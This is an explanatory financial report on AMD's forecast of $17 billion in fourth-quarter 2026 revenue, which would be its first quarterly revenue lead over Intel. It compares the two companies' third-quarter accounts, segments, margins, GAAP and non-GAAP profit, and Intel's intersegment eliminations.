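# AMD's $17 billion forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 and its first expected revenue lead over Intel

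## AMD, Intel and how quarterly results and forecasts are read

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel are American chip companies that compete in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in PCs and servers. On 3 November 2026, AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter of the year. Intel had already forecast $15 billion to $16 billion for the same quarter. If both forecasts hold, AMD's quarterly revenue will exceed Intel's for the first time (Dina, 2026, *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*). That has not happened yet (Lilly, 2026, *AMD On Pace To Top Intel In Revenue For First Time*). The quarter runs until 26 December, and neither company has reported results for it.

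Intel published its third-quarter results and fourth-quarter forecast first, on Thursday 29 October, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). AMD followed on Tuesday 3 November, after the US stock market had closed, which is why much of the coverage is dated 4 November. This includes Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*, the article to which Dina traces the comparison with Intel, which puts AMD's announcement "late on Tuesday". Intel's forecast was already public when AMD's appeared, so readers could compare the two immediately. No move in Intel's share price before 3 November was a reaction to AMD's $17 billion forecast.

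### What the two companies sell

Both companies' CPUs use x86, a set of basic machine instructions, so most software written for one company's processors will run on the other's, and computer makers can buy from either. AMD's server CPUs are called EPYC and its PC chips Ryzen. Intel's server CPUs are called Xeon. In its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, AMD names Intel as its primary competitor in PC processors, and Intel and Nvidia in data centers.

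Nvidia is on that list because AMD also makes AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. AMD's Instinct accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. AMD has also begun to sell accelerators as part of a rack-scale system called Helios, a full cabinet of processors, accelerators and networking that a customer buys as one machine. Beyond the data center, AMD supplies the main chips for Sony's PlayStation 5 and Microsoft's Xbox Series S and X consoles, graphics cards for PCs, and embedded chips for cars, medical equipment, factory machinery and telecoms gear.

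Intel also has accelerators, including a forthcoming line called GPU D-Series, but CPUs are the core of its business. Unlike AMD, it owns factories. Intel's *Form 10-K* describes the company as an integrated design manufacturer, meaning that it designs chips, develops the processes for making them, and makes most of them in its own plants. It also offers to make chips for other companies. A foundry is a business that manufactures chips, whether for its owner's product divisions or for outsiders, and Intel runs its plants as a division called Intel Foundry.

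AMD has no chip factories. It designs its processors and pays foundries, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. It took the same approach when it expanded into whole machines. In March 2025 it bought ZT Systems, a builder of data center equipment. It kept the design staff and sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina that October.

The two models limit a company's quarterly sales in different ways. Intel has to pay for its plants whether or not they are full, and when demand jumps it can ship only what those plants make and what it buys from other foundries. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that raising the supply of Xeon chips was an immediate priority, Xinhua reported. AMD avoids the cost of building factories but depends on the capacity TSMC allots to it.

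AMD's forecast lead over Intel is in total company revenue. AMD's total includes accelerators and console chips, and Intel's includes some manufacturing for other companies, so AMD could pass Intel in revenue while still selling fewer CPUs.

### The terms in an earnings report

Revenue is the value of what a company sold in a period, before subtracting costs. AMD's was $13.377 billion in the third quarter, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. A chipmaker's direct customer is usually a computer maker, a cloud company or a distributor, rather than the person who ends up using the chip. The industry calls the chipmaker's sales sell-in and the later sales to final buyers sell-through. Revenue measures sell-in, which can exceed sell-through while distributors build up stock and fall below it while they run stock down. According to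 AMD's annual report, its distributors typically hold an inventory of its products, and most have some protection against price cuts and limited rights to return goods.

A segment is a part of a company whose revenue and profit the company reports separately. AMD has three segments: Data Center; Client and Gaming, which covers PC processors, graphics cards and console chips; and Embedded. Data Center brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, a little under two-thirds of AMD's revenue. Each company defines its own segments and can change them. AMD merged its Client and Gaming segments at the start of 2025 and adjusted its earlier figures to match.

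Intel's segment revenues add up to more than its total revenue because some segments sell to each other. Intel Foundry had third-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, mostly from Intel's own product divisions. To reach its company total of $16.5 billion, Intel subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions, known as intersegment eliminations (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). Otherwise, it would count the same chip twice, once when the foundry passed it to a product division and again when a customer bought it.

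Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products sold. AMD's third-quarter gross margin of 54 percent means that $54 of every $100 in sales remained after those costs. Operating income is what remains after also subtracting research, sales and administrative expenses. Net income is operating income adjusted for interest, tax, and gains and losses on investments. Earnings per share is net income divided by the number of shares, and the "diluted" version also counts shares that the company may have to issue later, for instance to employees.

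Companies usually publish two versions of their profit. The GAAP version follows generally accepted accounting principles, the rules that US companies must use. The non-GAAP version leaves out items that management considers unrepresentative of the business. These commonly include pay in shares and amortization, the gradual writing-off of what the company paid for acquired technology. AMD excluded $261 million of this amortization from its non-GAAP gross margin calculation for the first quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, its net income was $2.43 billion under GAAP and $3.47 billion on its non-GAAP measure.

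AMD's adjustments include an unusual item, customer warrants. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price, and companies sometimes give them to customers in return for orders. A warrant's value moves with the share price, so it can change substantially in a quarter even if no cash changes hands. Blackwood reports a $1.097 billion change in the value of AMD's customer warrant liabilities in the third quarter and advises reading the GAAP and non-GAAP figures together.

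Whether Intel shows a profit or a loss can depend on the measure used. Intel (2026) reported in July that it lost $2.16 a share under GAAP in the second quarter of 2026 but earned $0.42 a share on its non-GAAP measure. In its outlook tables, Intel forecasts gross margin and earnings per share on both bases but gives only one forecast for revenue. AMD's $17 billion can therefore be compared with Intel's $15 billion to $16 billion without choosing between GAAP and non-GAAP.

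Those two numbers are guidance, a company's published forecast of its next quarter's results. AMD usually gives a midpoint and a margin around it. For the second quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) forecast $11.2 billion, plus or minus $300 million. Intel gives a range, which for the same quarter was $13.8 billion to $14.8 billion (Intel, 2026).

Investors compare guidance and results with the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' forecasts. Several firms compile one from different sets of analysts, so the figures can differ. Dina cites estimates from the data company LSEG of $13.09 billion for AMD's third quarter and $16.2 billion for its fourth. 财经网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese financial site Caijing, gives $13.08 billion for the third quarter. The difference is trivial here because AMD's revenue was about $300 million above both figures, but a company whose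 results are close to the estimates may beat one and miss another.

### Whether the quarters match

Companies choose their own fiscal calendars, but AMD's and Intel's fourth quarters cover the same days. AMD's fiscal year has 52 or 53 weeks and ends on the last Saturday in December, according to the annual-report text in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Its last three fiscal years ended on 30 December 2023, 28 December 2024 and 27 December 2025, according to a note to AMD's accounts copied in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting*. The same three dates head the columns of a note to Intel's accounts, *Earnings (Loss) Per Share and Stockholders' Equity*.

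AMD's and Intel's fiscal calendars have continued to match in 2026. The companies' quarterly filings, AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) and Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), both cover a first quarter that ended on 28 March, and both companies closed their third quarter on 26 September. Their fourth quarter therefore began on 27 September and lasts thirteen weeks, ending on the last Saturday of December, the 26th.

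A fiscal year occasionally has a 53rd week, which can distort comparisons between the two companies. If one company had fourteen weeks in its quarter and the other thirteen, the longer quarter would contain about 8 percent more selling time. At the level of AMD's forecast, an extra week is worth about $1.3 billion in revenue, more than the $1 billion between that forecast and the top of Intel's range. Neither company has an extra week in 2026.

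### What each kind of evidence can show

A company's accounts are the strongest available evidence of what it sold, although only the full-year figures are audited. They cover only past sales, so third-quarter revenue includes nothing sold after 26 September. Intel published its third-quarter results about five weeks after the quarter ended, and AMD a few days later. At the same pace, the fourth-quarter results, which will show whether AMD passed Intel, should appear in late January and early February 2027.

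Guidance is what management expects, and management can see orders, factory schedules and shipments to date that outsiders can't. AMD gave its forecast more than five weeks into the thirteen-week quarter, and Intel gave its own nearly five weeks in, so each forecast included sales the company had already made.

AMD's revenue lead over Intel is still a forecast, and Intel recently exceeded its own guidance by a wide margin. Its second-quarter revenue was $16.1 billion, $1.3 billion above the top of its range. If Intel exceeded the top of its fourth-quarter range by as much, its revenue would pass $17 billion. AMD's second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, as AMD (2026) reported in August, at the upper edge of its range. In the third quarter, AMD exceeded the high end of its guidance, according to its chief executive, Lisa Su, while Intel finished within its range of $15.8 billion to $16.8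 billion. Neither company fell below its range in these two quarters. That might make one more confident that AMD will reach $17 billion, but it is equally a reason to think that Intel could exceed $16 billion.

AMD has particular reason for caution because its sales generally depend on product forecasts from customers, who typically do not commit to a minimum purchase. Both companies warn investors in their annual reports against relying too heavily on forward-looking statements, and both disclaim any general duty to update them. So if neither has revised its forecast since early November, that is only weak evidence that the quarter is going to plan.

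Share price movements show how far the news differed from what investors already expected. Intel's shares fell by as much as 30.3 percent on 30 October, the day after its results, according to a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). The headline pairs the fall with Intel's nine-month loss of $11.4 billion, but that loss all dates from the first half of the year, and investors had known about it since July. In the third quarter, Intel made a profit of $3.3 billion and its revenue rose 21 percent. The outlook was new and unwelcome, and Dina attributes the fall to it.

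The 30 percent fall in Intel's share price is poor evidence about whether the company will sell $15 billion or $16 billion of chips by 26 December, because investors were reacting to more than the revenue forecast. On the same day, Intel projected a drop in GAAP gross margin from 43 percent to 37.1 percent, and its managers said they expected the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. Much of this news concerns profits in later years.

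## AMD's accounts for the third quarter of 2026

AMD's revenue for the thirteen weeks to 26 September 2026 was $13.377 billion, more than in any earlier quarter. In August, AMD had forecast $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million, so revenue exceeded the top of that range by $77 million. Revenue was $4.131 billion, or 45 percent, higher than in the third quarter of 2025. It was $1.841 billion, or 16 percent, higher than in the second quarter of 2026, Blackwood reports.

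AMD's GAAP operating income was $2.832 billion, up 42 percent from the previous quarter and 123 percent from a year earlier, while revenue rose 45 percent over the year. GAAP gross margin was 54 percent, the same as in the second quarter and two points higher than a year earlier. Over the year, operating income rose from about $14 to $21 for every $100 of sales. The higher gross margin accounted for about $2 of that $7 increase, and the other $5 came from research, sales and administrative costs growing more slowly than revenue. The margins imply that those costs rose by about a quarter, from roughly $3.5 billion to $4.4 billion. AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, calls this operating leverage. Designing a chip costs much the same however many AMD sells, so design costs take up a smaller share of revenue when sales grow and a larger share when they fall.

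### Why AMD has two figures for profit

AMD's net income was $2.428 billion under GAAP, or $1.46 a diluted share, and $3.471 billion on its non-GAAP measure, or $2.09 a share. An unlabeled figure of $3.47 billion for AMD's net income is the non-GAAP one. GAAP net income rose 95 percent from a year earlier and non-GAAP net income rose 77 percent, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Ifeng.

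AMD's non-GAAP profit exceeded its GAAP profit by $1.043 billion. Gross margin was 54 percent under GAAP and 56 percent on AMD's non-GAAP measure. Those two points of revenue are worth roughly $270 million, close to the $261 million of amortization that AMD left out when calculating non-GAAP gross margin in the first quarter. At operating income, the gap was $1.091 billion ($2.832 billion against $3.923 billion). The additional $800 million or so lies in research, sales and administrative costs, where companies record most of their stock-based compensation. Items below operating income took $404 million from the GAAP figure and $452 million from the non-GAAP one, which narrowed the gap by $48 million.

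The $1.097 billion change in the value of AMD's customer warrants almost certainly doesn't explain the $1.043 billion gap, although the two amounts are close. AMD excluded about $1 billion of costs from adjusted operating income in each of the four previous quarters too. If the warrants accounted for this quarter's gap, there would be no room in it for the usual share-based pay and amortization.

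The warrant item more likely sits below operating income, as changes in the value of a financial liability normally do. Under GAAP, a rise in the warrants' value is a loss for AMD and a fall is a gain. AMD's exclusions below operating income came to a net $48 million, so other items of about the same size as the warrant item must have offset it. The warrant adjustment affects neither non-GAAP profit nor free cash flow, according to *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a summary and translated transcript of AMD's earnings call published by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

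Most of the costs left out of the larger, non-GAAP profit figure recur every quarter. Share pay in particular is a current cost, which existing shareholders bear by owning a smaller part of the company. But GAAP net income is a poor guide to how the business changed between the second and third quarters. It rose only 6 percent from the second quarter, when AMD's net income of $2.3 billion was higher than its operating income of $2.0 billion. Tax normally makes net income the smaller of the two, so gains from outside the ordinary business must have lifted the second-quarter figure. Operating income, whether GAAP or non-GAAP, is a better measure of the change.

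### The segments

AMD reports revenue for client (PC processors) and gaming separately but gives one combined operating profit. In the table, dollar amounts are in billions and changes are from the third quarter of 2025.

| Segment | Revenue | Change | Operating profit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center | 8.546 | +97% | 2.882 | +168% |
| Client and Gaming | 3.722 | −8% | 0.573 | −34% |
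| of which client | 2.949 | +7% | | |
| of which gaming | 0.773 | −40% | | |
| Embedded | 1.109 | +29% | 0.453 | +60% |
| Total | 13.377 | +45% | 3.908 | +76% |

The segments' revenues add up exactly to AMD's total, so AMD, unlike Intel, has no sales between divisions to subtract. The segments' operating profits add up to $3.908 billion, which is $15 million less than AMD's non-GAAP operating income and more than $1 billion above the GAAP figure. AMD evidently excludes stock-based compensation and amortization from its segment results, so the segment profits are comparable with the company's non-GAAP profit.

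Data Center added slightly more revenue over the year than AMD as a whole, because the other businesses together shrank a little. Data Center revenue was $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025), and has since grown by about $4.2 billion. Total company revenue grew by $4.131 billion. Based on their growth rates, embedded products added about $250 million and PC processors about $190 million, while gaming revenue fell by about $515 million.

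Data Center also accounted for nearly all of AMD's revenue growth from the second quarter. Its revenue rose by about $1.8 billion, while revenue from the rest of the company was about $4.8 billion in both quarters.

Data Center's operating profit rose from $1.074 billion a year earlier to $2.882 billion, and its operating margin rose from 25 percent to about 34 percent. The margin increased because each additional dollar of revenue added about 43 cents of operating profit. AMD attributes the growth to demand for EPYC processors and the launch of its MI450 series of Instinct accelerators.

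AMD (2025) reported no revenue from shipments of its MI308 accelerator to China in the year-earlier quarter. The 97 percent growth rate is slightly higher because the base excludes those sales.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, credited the 7 percent growth in its PC business to Ryzen laptop processors and said that business customers were becoming a larger part of the total. She said that PC sales to final buyers slowed toward the end of the quarter because higher prices for memory and other components discouraged them. She added that AMD was keeping its shipments in line with those final sales so that unsold chips would not build up at computer makers and distributors. If so, the $2.949 billion is a fair measure of demand during the quarter, but AMD did not publish the figures for final sales that would confirm this.

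In the second quarter, gaming revenue had already fallen 31 percent from a year earlier, and AMD warned of further decline, according to *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year* (Roach, 2026). The 40 percent drop in the third quarter came mainly from semi-custom chips, such as those for consoles. Su said this was normal at this stage of a console's life. Revenue from gaming graphics cards also fell from a year earlier, although distributors sold more of them than in the second quarter. Gaming is now about 6 percent of AMD's revenue, down from about 14 percent a year earlier, so a further fall of 40 percent would reduce quarterly revenue by about $300 million.

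The combined profit of Client and Gaming fell by $294 million, while their revenue fell by about $325 million. Profit doesn't usually fall by almost as much as revenue, because a company that sells fewer chips also pays for fewer chips. Either the lost sales were exceptionally profitable, or AMD earned less on its remaining sales, perhaps because of higher costs or lower prices. AMD reports one profit figure for both businesses, so outsiders can't tell which.

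Embedded, the smallest segment, has the highest operating margin, at about 41 percent. Su reported strong demand from aerospace, car, telecoms and industrial customers. She said the segment's growth had been speeding up for several quarters.

### Server CPUs and accelerators

The $8.5 billion Data Center figure covers both EPYC server CPUs and Instinct accelerators, as TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) notes. AMD does not publish a dollar figure for either, so the total is not directly comparable with Intel's Xeon sales.

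*AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Su said on the earnings call that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled over the year, against an earlier outlook of more than 80 percent growth. The data center segment as a whole grew 97 percent. If server CPU sales more than doubled, the rest of the segment, which is mainly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97 percent. AMD's older server business therefore grew faster than its AI accelerators that year.

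AMD expects revenue from data center AI to overtake revenue from server CPUs in the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网, so server CPUs must still have been the larger business in the third. If the two make up nearly all of the segment, server CPUs brought in roughly $4.3 billion or more, and accelerators brought in less than that. AMD disclosed nothing that sets a lower limit for accelerator revenue, although Su called Instinct revenue a record.

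The two businesses are linked. A server full of accelerators needs a CPU, known as the head node or host processor, to feed them data and coordinate their work. Su said OpenAI chose an EPYC processor for this job in its first platform built around its own custom accelerators, so AMD can sell CPUs even for machines that use someone else's AI chips. She also attributed much of the growth in cloud sales to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several applications and spend much of their time on ordinary software that runs on CPUs. A slump in AI spending would probably hurt both halves of the segment, so the near-even split between CPUs and accelerators protects AMD less than a split between unrelated businesses would.

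AMD does not divide the segment's operating profit by product either. Most of it may have come from EPYC, with the new accelerators contributing little while production is still starting up, or the accelerators may already be as profitable as the CPUs. Which of these is true affects AMD's margins as accelerators become the larger part of the segment.

### The last five quarters

Amounts in this table are again in billions of dollars, except earnings per share. Where a cell has two figures, the first is GAAP and the second is non-GAAP.

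| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income | Net income | Earnings per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 9.2 | 52% / 54% | 1.3 / 2.2 | 1.2 / 2.0 | $0.75 / $1.20 |
| Q4 2025 | 10.3 | 54% / 57% | 1.8 / 2.9 | 1.5 / 2.5 | $0.92 / $1.53 |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3 | 53% / 55% | 1.5 / 2.5 | 1.4 / 2.3 | $0.84 / $1.37 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.5 | 54% / 56% | 2.0 / 3.1 | 2.3 / 2.8 | $1.38 / $1.66 |
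| Q3 2026 | 13.4 | 54% / 56% | 2.8 / 3.9 | 2.4 / 3.5 | $1.46 / $2.09 |

AMD (2026) reported in February that its 2025 revenue was $34.6 billion. It passed that total in the first nine months of 2026, with revenue of about $35.2 billion.

Revenue has risen unevenly. It grew about 11 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, then stayed at $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while operating income fell. In announcing those results, AMD (2026) said that Data Center had become the main driver of its growth. Revenue then rose about 12 percent in the second quarter and 16 percent in the third. According to Su, Data Center's growth from one quarter to the next has sped up throughout 2026.

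AMD's company-wide gross margin has stayed between 52 and 54 percent under GAAP while quarterly sales rose by almost half. The margin might fall once AMD sells more Helios racks, which contain memory and other parts that it has to buy from suppliers. AMD only began to ship the racks' MI455X accelerators and Venice, its newest EPYC processor, in volume during the third quarter, so the accounts do not yet show whether customers will reorder either product.

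Five quarters of accounts are not enough to show how long growth like this will last, and AMD's growth rates have recently been a poor guide to the following year. Constellation Research reported that in the third quarter of 2025, AMD's PC sales were up 46 percent on the year and its data center sales 22 percent. A year later, PC growth had dropped to 7 percent and data center growth had risen to 97 percent, so anyone projecting the 2025 rates forward would have wrongly expected PCs to drive growth.

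### Why free cash flow fell

AMD's free cash flow fell by almost two thirds from a year earlier, Dina reports, in a quarter of record revenue. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on equipment and buildings. The fall looks steep partly because free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 had been a record, according to AMD. GAAP net income almost doubled over the same twelve months.

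AMD attributed the gap between its profit and its cash flow to inventory, according to 东方财富网's summary of the earnings call. Its stock of materials, unfinished chips and finished products rose to $11.5 billion, mainly to supply data center customers. AMD has to pay its foundry and other suppliers well before it can deliver a processor, let alone a full rack. Under accounting rules, that cost stays on the balance sheet as inventory and reduces profit only when the product sells. A company preparing for much higher sales can therefore report record profits while it has little cash coming in.

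AMD's inventory is large relative to its sales. With a gross margin of 54 percent, the products it sold in the third quarter had direct costs of about $6.2 billion. At that rate, $11.5 billion of inventory would last about 24 weeks. If fourth-quarter revenue reaches the forecast $17 billion at the same margin, the inventory would last about 19 weeks. Much of it is probably work in progress, since an advanced chip takes months to make and package.

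A large inventory gives AMD's forecast some support, because the company can't deliver $17 billion of products that it hasn't made or bought. It is also a risk, because if customers postpone their orders, for instance because a data center has no power supply yet, AMD will have paid for chips that lose value as newer ones appear. It would then have to write down the inventory, which would reduce its gross margin.

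Hsiao (2026) writes in *AMD's data center surge shifts growth toward AI systems* that AMD's next test is whether its expansion in AI systems and server processors can generate more cash without eroding margins. Fourth-quarter results may not settle this, since capital spending and inventory building will keep tying up cash, according to 东方财富网. Another quarter of weak cash flow alone would not mean that AMD's products were failing to sell, but another jump in inventory combined with revenue well below $17 billion would be a much worse sign.

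## Intel's accounts for the same quarter, set beside AMD's

Intel's third-quarter revenue was $16.51 billion, about $3.1 billion more than AMD's $13.377 billion, but it grew 21 percent from a year earlier while AMD's grew 45 percent. Intel's Data Center and AI segment accounted for all of the company's growth, adding about $3.2 billion when total revenue rose by $2.9 billion. The segment's revenue rose 78 percent to $7.3 billion, its fastest growth in 15 years, according to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026). Revenue from the Client Computing and Physical AI Group, which sells Intel's PC chips, fell 5 percent to $8.1 billion.

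Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said the company had exceeded its guidance for revenue, gross margin and earnings per share, Blackwood reports. Intel's revenue beat the $16.3 billion midpoint of its guidance range but not the $16.8 billion top.

### Why net income fell in a better quarter

Intel's GAAP gross margin rose to 43 percent from 38.2 percent a year earlier, and its GAAP operating margin rose to 15.3 percent from 5 percent (Intel, 2025). These margins imply that operating income rose from about $0.7 billion to $2.5 billion. Yet GAAP net income fell 18 percent, from $4.06 billion to $3.32 billion, or $0.60 a share.

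In both quarters, net income was higher than operating income, so Intel must have made gains outside its ordinary business. The gains were much larger in the 2025 quarter, at more than $3 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from Intel's sale of 51 percent of Altera, a maker of programmable chips, in September 2025.

The gain in the 2026 quarter may have come from an unusual liability, Intel shares held in escrow for the US Department of Commerce, which receives them as Intel carries out a government chipmaking agreement. Because Intel counts these shares as a liability, it records a rise in their value as a loss, as AMD does with its customer warrants. In the second quarter, Intel recorded a $12.5 billion loss on them, which turned operating income of $1.8 billion into a net loss of $11 billion. If Intel's share price was lower at the end of September than at the end of June, the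 shares would have produced a gain. Net income alone does not show whether the gain came from these shares or from Intel's investments in other companies.

Intel's non-GAAP measure leaves out all of these gains and losses. On that basis, net income was $2.8 billion, up 169 percent, and earnings were $0.52 a share, up from $0.23. Intel's non-GAAP profit was therefore lower than its GAAP profit, whereas AMD's was higher. For both companies, operating income is the better guide to how the business changed.

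### How $22.8 billion of segment revenue becomes $16.5 billion

Intel Foundry's revenue rose 58 percent to $6.7 billion, but very little of it counts toward Intel's total, because Intel subtracts what its divisions pay each other. If the foundry charges the data center division $40 for a server chip, and the division sells the chip to a cloud company for $100, the two segments report $140 in revenue between them, but Intel's total includes only the $100 from the cloud company.

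In the third quarter, these intersegment eliminations came to $6.3 billion. The foundry's sales to outside customers were only $411 million, according to the ZDNet Korea report *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026). The other $6.3 billion of the foundry's $6.7 billion in sales was internal, which matches the eliminations. The table shows the full reconciliation in billions of dollars.

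| Part of Intel | Reported revenue | Sales within Intel | Sales to outside customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client Computing and Physical AI | 8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Data Center and AI | 7.3 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Intel Foundry | 6.7 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| All other | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 22.8 | 6.3 | 16.5 |

The $0.7 billion for "all other" is what remains after subtracting everything else, so it could be off by $0.1 billion or more because of rounding. It is close to the $701 million Intel reported for these businesses in the second quarter. They include Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems for cars, IMS, which makes equipment for chip production, and some startups. Altera was also in this group until Intel sold a majority stake in it, so Intel's revenue includes Altera's sales for most of the year-earlier quarter but not for the latest one. Excluding Altera's sales would make Intel's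 21 percent growth rate slightly higher.

In the second quarter, Intel Foundry had revenue of $5.765 billion, including $293 million from outside customers, according to Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*. The remaining $5.472 billion came from sales to Intel's other divisions, which account for all but about $5 million of Intel's $5.477 billion in eliminations.

Intel Foundry's revenue rose by more than $900 million between the second and third quarters. Only $118 million of that came from outside customers, and 권 notes that some of it was for a one-off program. Analysts had expected $6.1 billion from the foundry, according to ServerNews' *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %* (2026), and it beat that forecast by $600 million. Intel's total revenue still matched their forecast almost exactly, because the total excludes the foundry's sales to Intel's own product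 divisions.

Foundry losses do not cancel out in the same way. If the chip in the example cost the foundry $50 to make, the foundry would lose $10 on it, and the data center division would have $60 left before its own expenses. Intel as a whole would have $50. The price one division charges another moves profit between them without changing the company's total.

Intel's two product segments made an operating profit of about $5.3 billion in the third quarter, $3 billion from data centers and $2.3 billion from PCs. Intel Foundry lost $1.9 billion. Costs that Intel does not assign to any segment, less the profits of the smaller businesses and some accounting adjustments, took off roughly another $0.9 billion, leaving the $2.5 billion of GAAP operating income.

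### The two companies line by line

Dollar amounts in this table are in billions, and some are calculated from rounded margins. AMD's three revenue lines add up to slightly less than its total because of rounding.

| Third quarter of 2026 | AMD | Intel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Data center | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| PC chips (for Intel, also edge devices) | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 1.1 |
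| GAAP gross margin | 54% | 43% |
| GAAP gross profit | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| GAAP operating income | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Non-GAAP operating income | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GAAP net income | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Non-GAAP net income | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Intel's lead in total revenue came entirely from PCs, where it sold about $5.2 billion more than AMD. It sold about $2 billion less than AMD in the other two lines combined. Intel expects its PC revenue to fall by about a fifth in the fourth quarter.

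AMD's data center revenue was about $1.2 billion higher than Intel's. A year earlier, the two were almost equal, at $4.3 billion for AMD and about $4.1 billion for Intel.

Intel could have sold more server chips if it had been able to make them. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand. Tan said two problems had held back output. Intel 3, the manufacturing process for its main Xeon line, was yielding too few working chips and taking too long, and the whole industry was short of substrates, the small boards on which Intel assembles the parts of a processor. An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he had not seen such shortages, but suspected this was because computer makers had reserved enough supply for the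 ordinary businesses he serves. He said the large cloud companies would take everything Intel had. Intel's $7.3 billion therefore depended partly on how many chips it could make, and its lost sales could account for some of AMD's lead.

Intel's revenue from PC chips was about 2.7 times AMD's. Neither company published the number of chips it sold, but Intel almost certainly sold far more. If they had sold the same number, Intel's average price would have been about 2.7 times AMD's, which is hard to believe because both companies supply the same computer makers.

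AMD had a slightly higher gross profit than Intel on $3.1 billion less revenue. Research, sales, administration and other operating expenses were also similar, at roughly $4.4 billion for AMD and $4.6 billion for Intel. The main difference was the direct cost of the products, about $6.2 billion at AMD and $9.4 billion at Intel.

AMD was also ahead on GAAP and non-GAAP operating income and on non-GAAP net income. Intel was ahead only on GAAP net income, because of gains from outside its ordinary business. Earnings per share are not useful for this comparison because Intel has more than three times as many shares as AMD.

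### Where the segments do not match

AMD's data center revenue includes Instinct accelerators, and Intel has no comparable business yet. Excluding accelerators would erase AMD's lead in data center revenue if they brought in more than $1.2 billion. They almost certainly did, since AMD expects its data center AI revenue to overtake its server CPU revenue as soon as the fourth quarter. Intel may well still lead in server CPUs.

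Intel's segment, too, contains more than Xeon chips. It includes what Intel calls purpose-built silicon, chips it designs for a particular customer's task, such as networking or security. Revenue from these chips more than doubled over the year and rose by over half from the second quarter, according to 권. The growth rates come without a dollar figure, so outsiders can't subtract custom chips from the $7.3 billion. AMD counts its best-known custom chips, those for game consoles, in its gaming business, so similar work appears in different parts of the two companies' accounts.

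Intel renamed its PC segment in 2026 to add "Physical AI", its term for AI in robots and other machines. The segment also sells chips for edge devices, which process data where they collect it, such as in a factory. Tan and Zinsner said edge sales were roughly 10 percent of the segment's revenue in the second quarter. If the share was the same in the third quarter, Intel's revenue from PC chips alone was about $7.3 billion, or 2.5 times AMD's.

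AMD puts its chips for factory machinery and cars in its Embedded segment. Intel is well ahead even if all of that segment is added to AMD's PC revenue, which brings the total to about $4.1 billion, about half of Intel's $8.1 billion. That total probably overstates AMD's comparable revenue, because Embedded includes products for aerospace and telecoms that Intel's PC group may not offer.

Data center profit margins are even harder to compare. Intel's segment had an operating margin of 42 percent, against 34 percent for AMD's. But Intel's margin excludes any loss the foundry makes on the chips it supplies, while AMD's reflects the full price it pays TSMC, including TSMC's profit. If Intel's two product segments absorbed the foundry's whole loss, their combined margin would drop from about 34 percent to 22 percent, below the 29 percent that AMD's segments earned together. That adjustment understates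 the margin on Intel's current products, because some of the foundry's spending is for processes not yet in production. A fair figure for Intel's data center margin is probably below 42 percent, but the accounts do not show how far below.

### What total revenue leaves out

Making its own chips does not add to Intel's total revenue. If Intel and AMD each sell a processor for $100, each records $100, although Intel may have manufactured its chip while AMD paid TSMC to make its own. TSMC records its share of the work on AMD's chip as revenue, but Intel removes Intel Foundry's share from its total as an intersegment elimination. If Intel split off its foundry as a separate company, the two companies would report combined revenue of about $22.8 billion without selling any more chips to outside customers.

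Revenue also does not show what the factories cost. At the end of June, Intel valued its property, plant and equipment at $105.7 billion after depreciation, the gradual write-off of their cost. Depreciation was $5.9 billion in the first half of the year, or almost $3 billion a quarter. It lowers operating income but uses no cash when it is recorded, which helps explain how Intel's operations brought in $5.1 billion of cash in the third quarter on operating income of $2.5 billion.

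Intel spends the cash when it builds or equips a plant. In July, the company raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to more than $20 billion, well above its revenue in any quarter this year. It also sold new shares to help pay for expansion. Martin puts the sale at $20 billion and Blackwood at $23 billion, a difference that would fit the usual option for banks to sell 15 percent more shares than first planned. The proceeds don't count as revenue, and the sale left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

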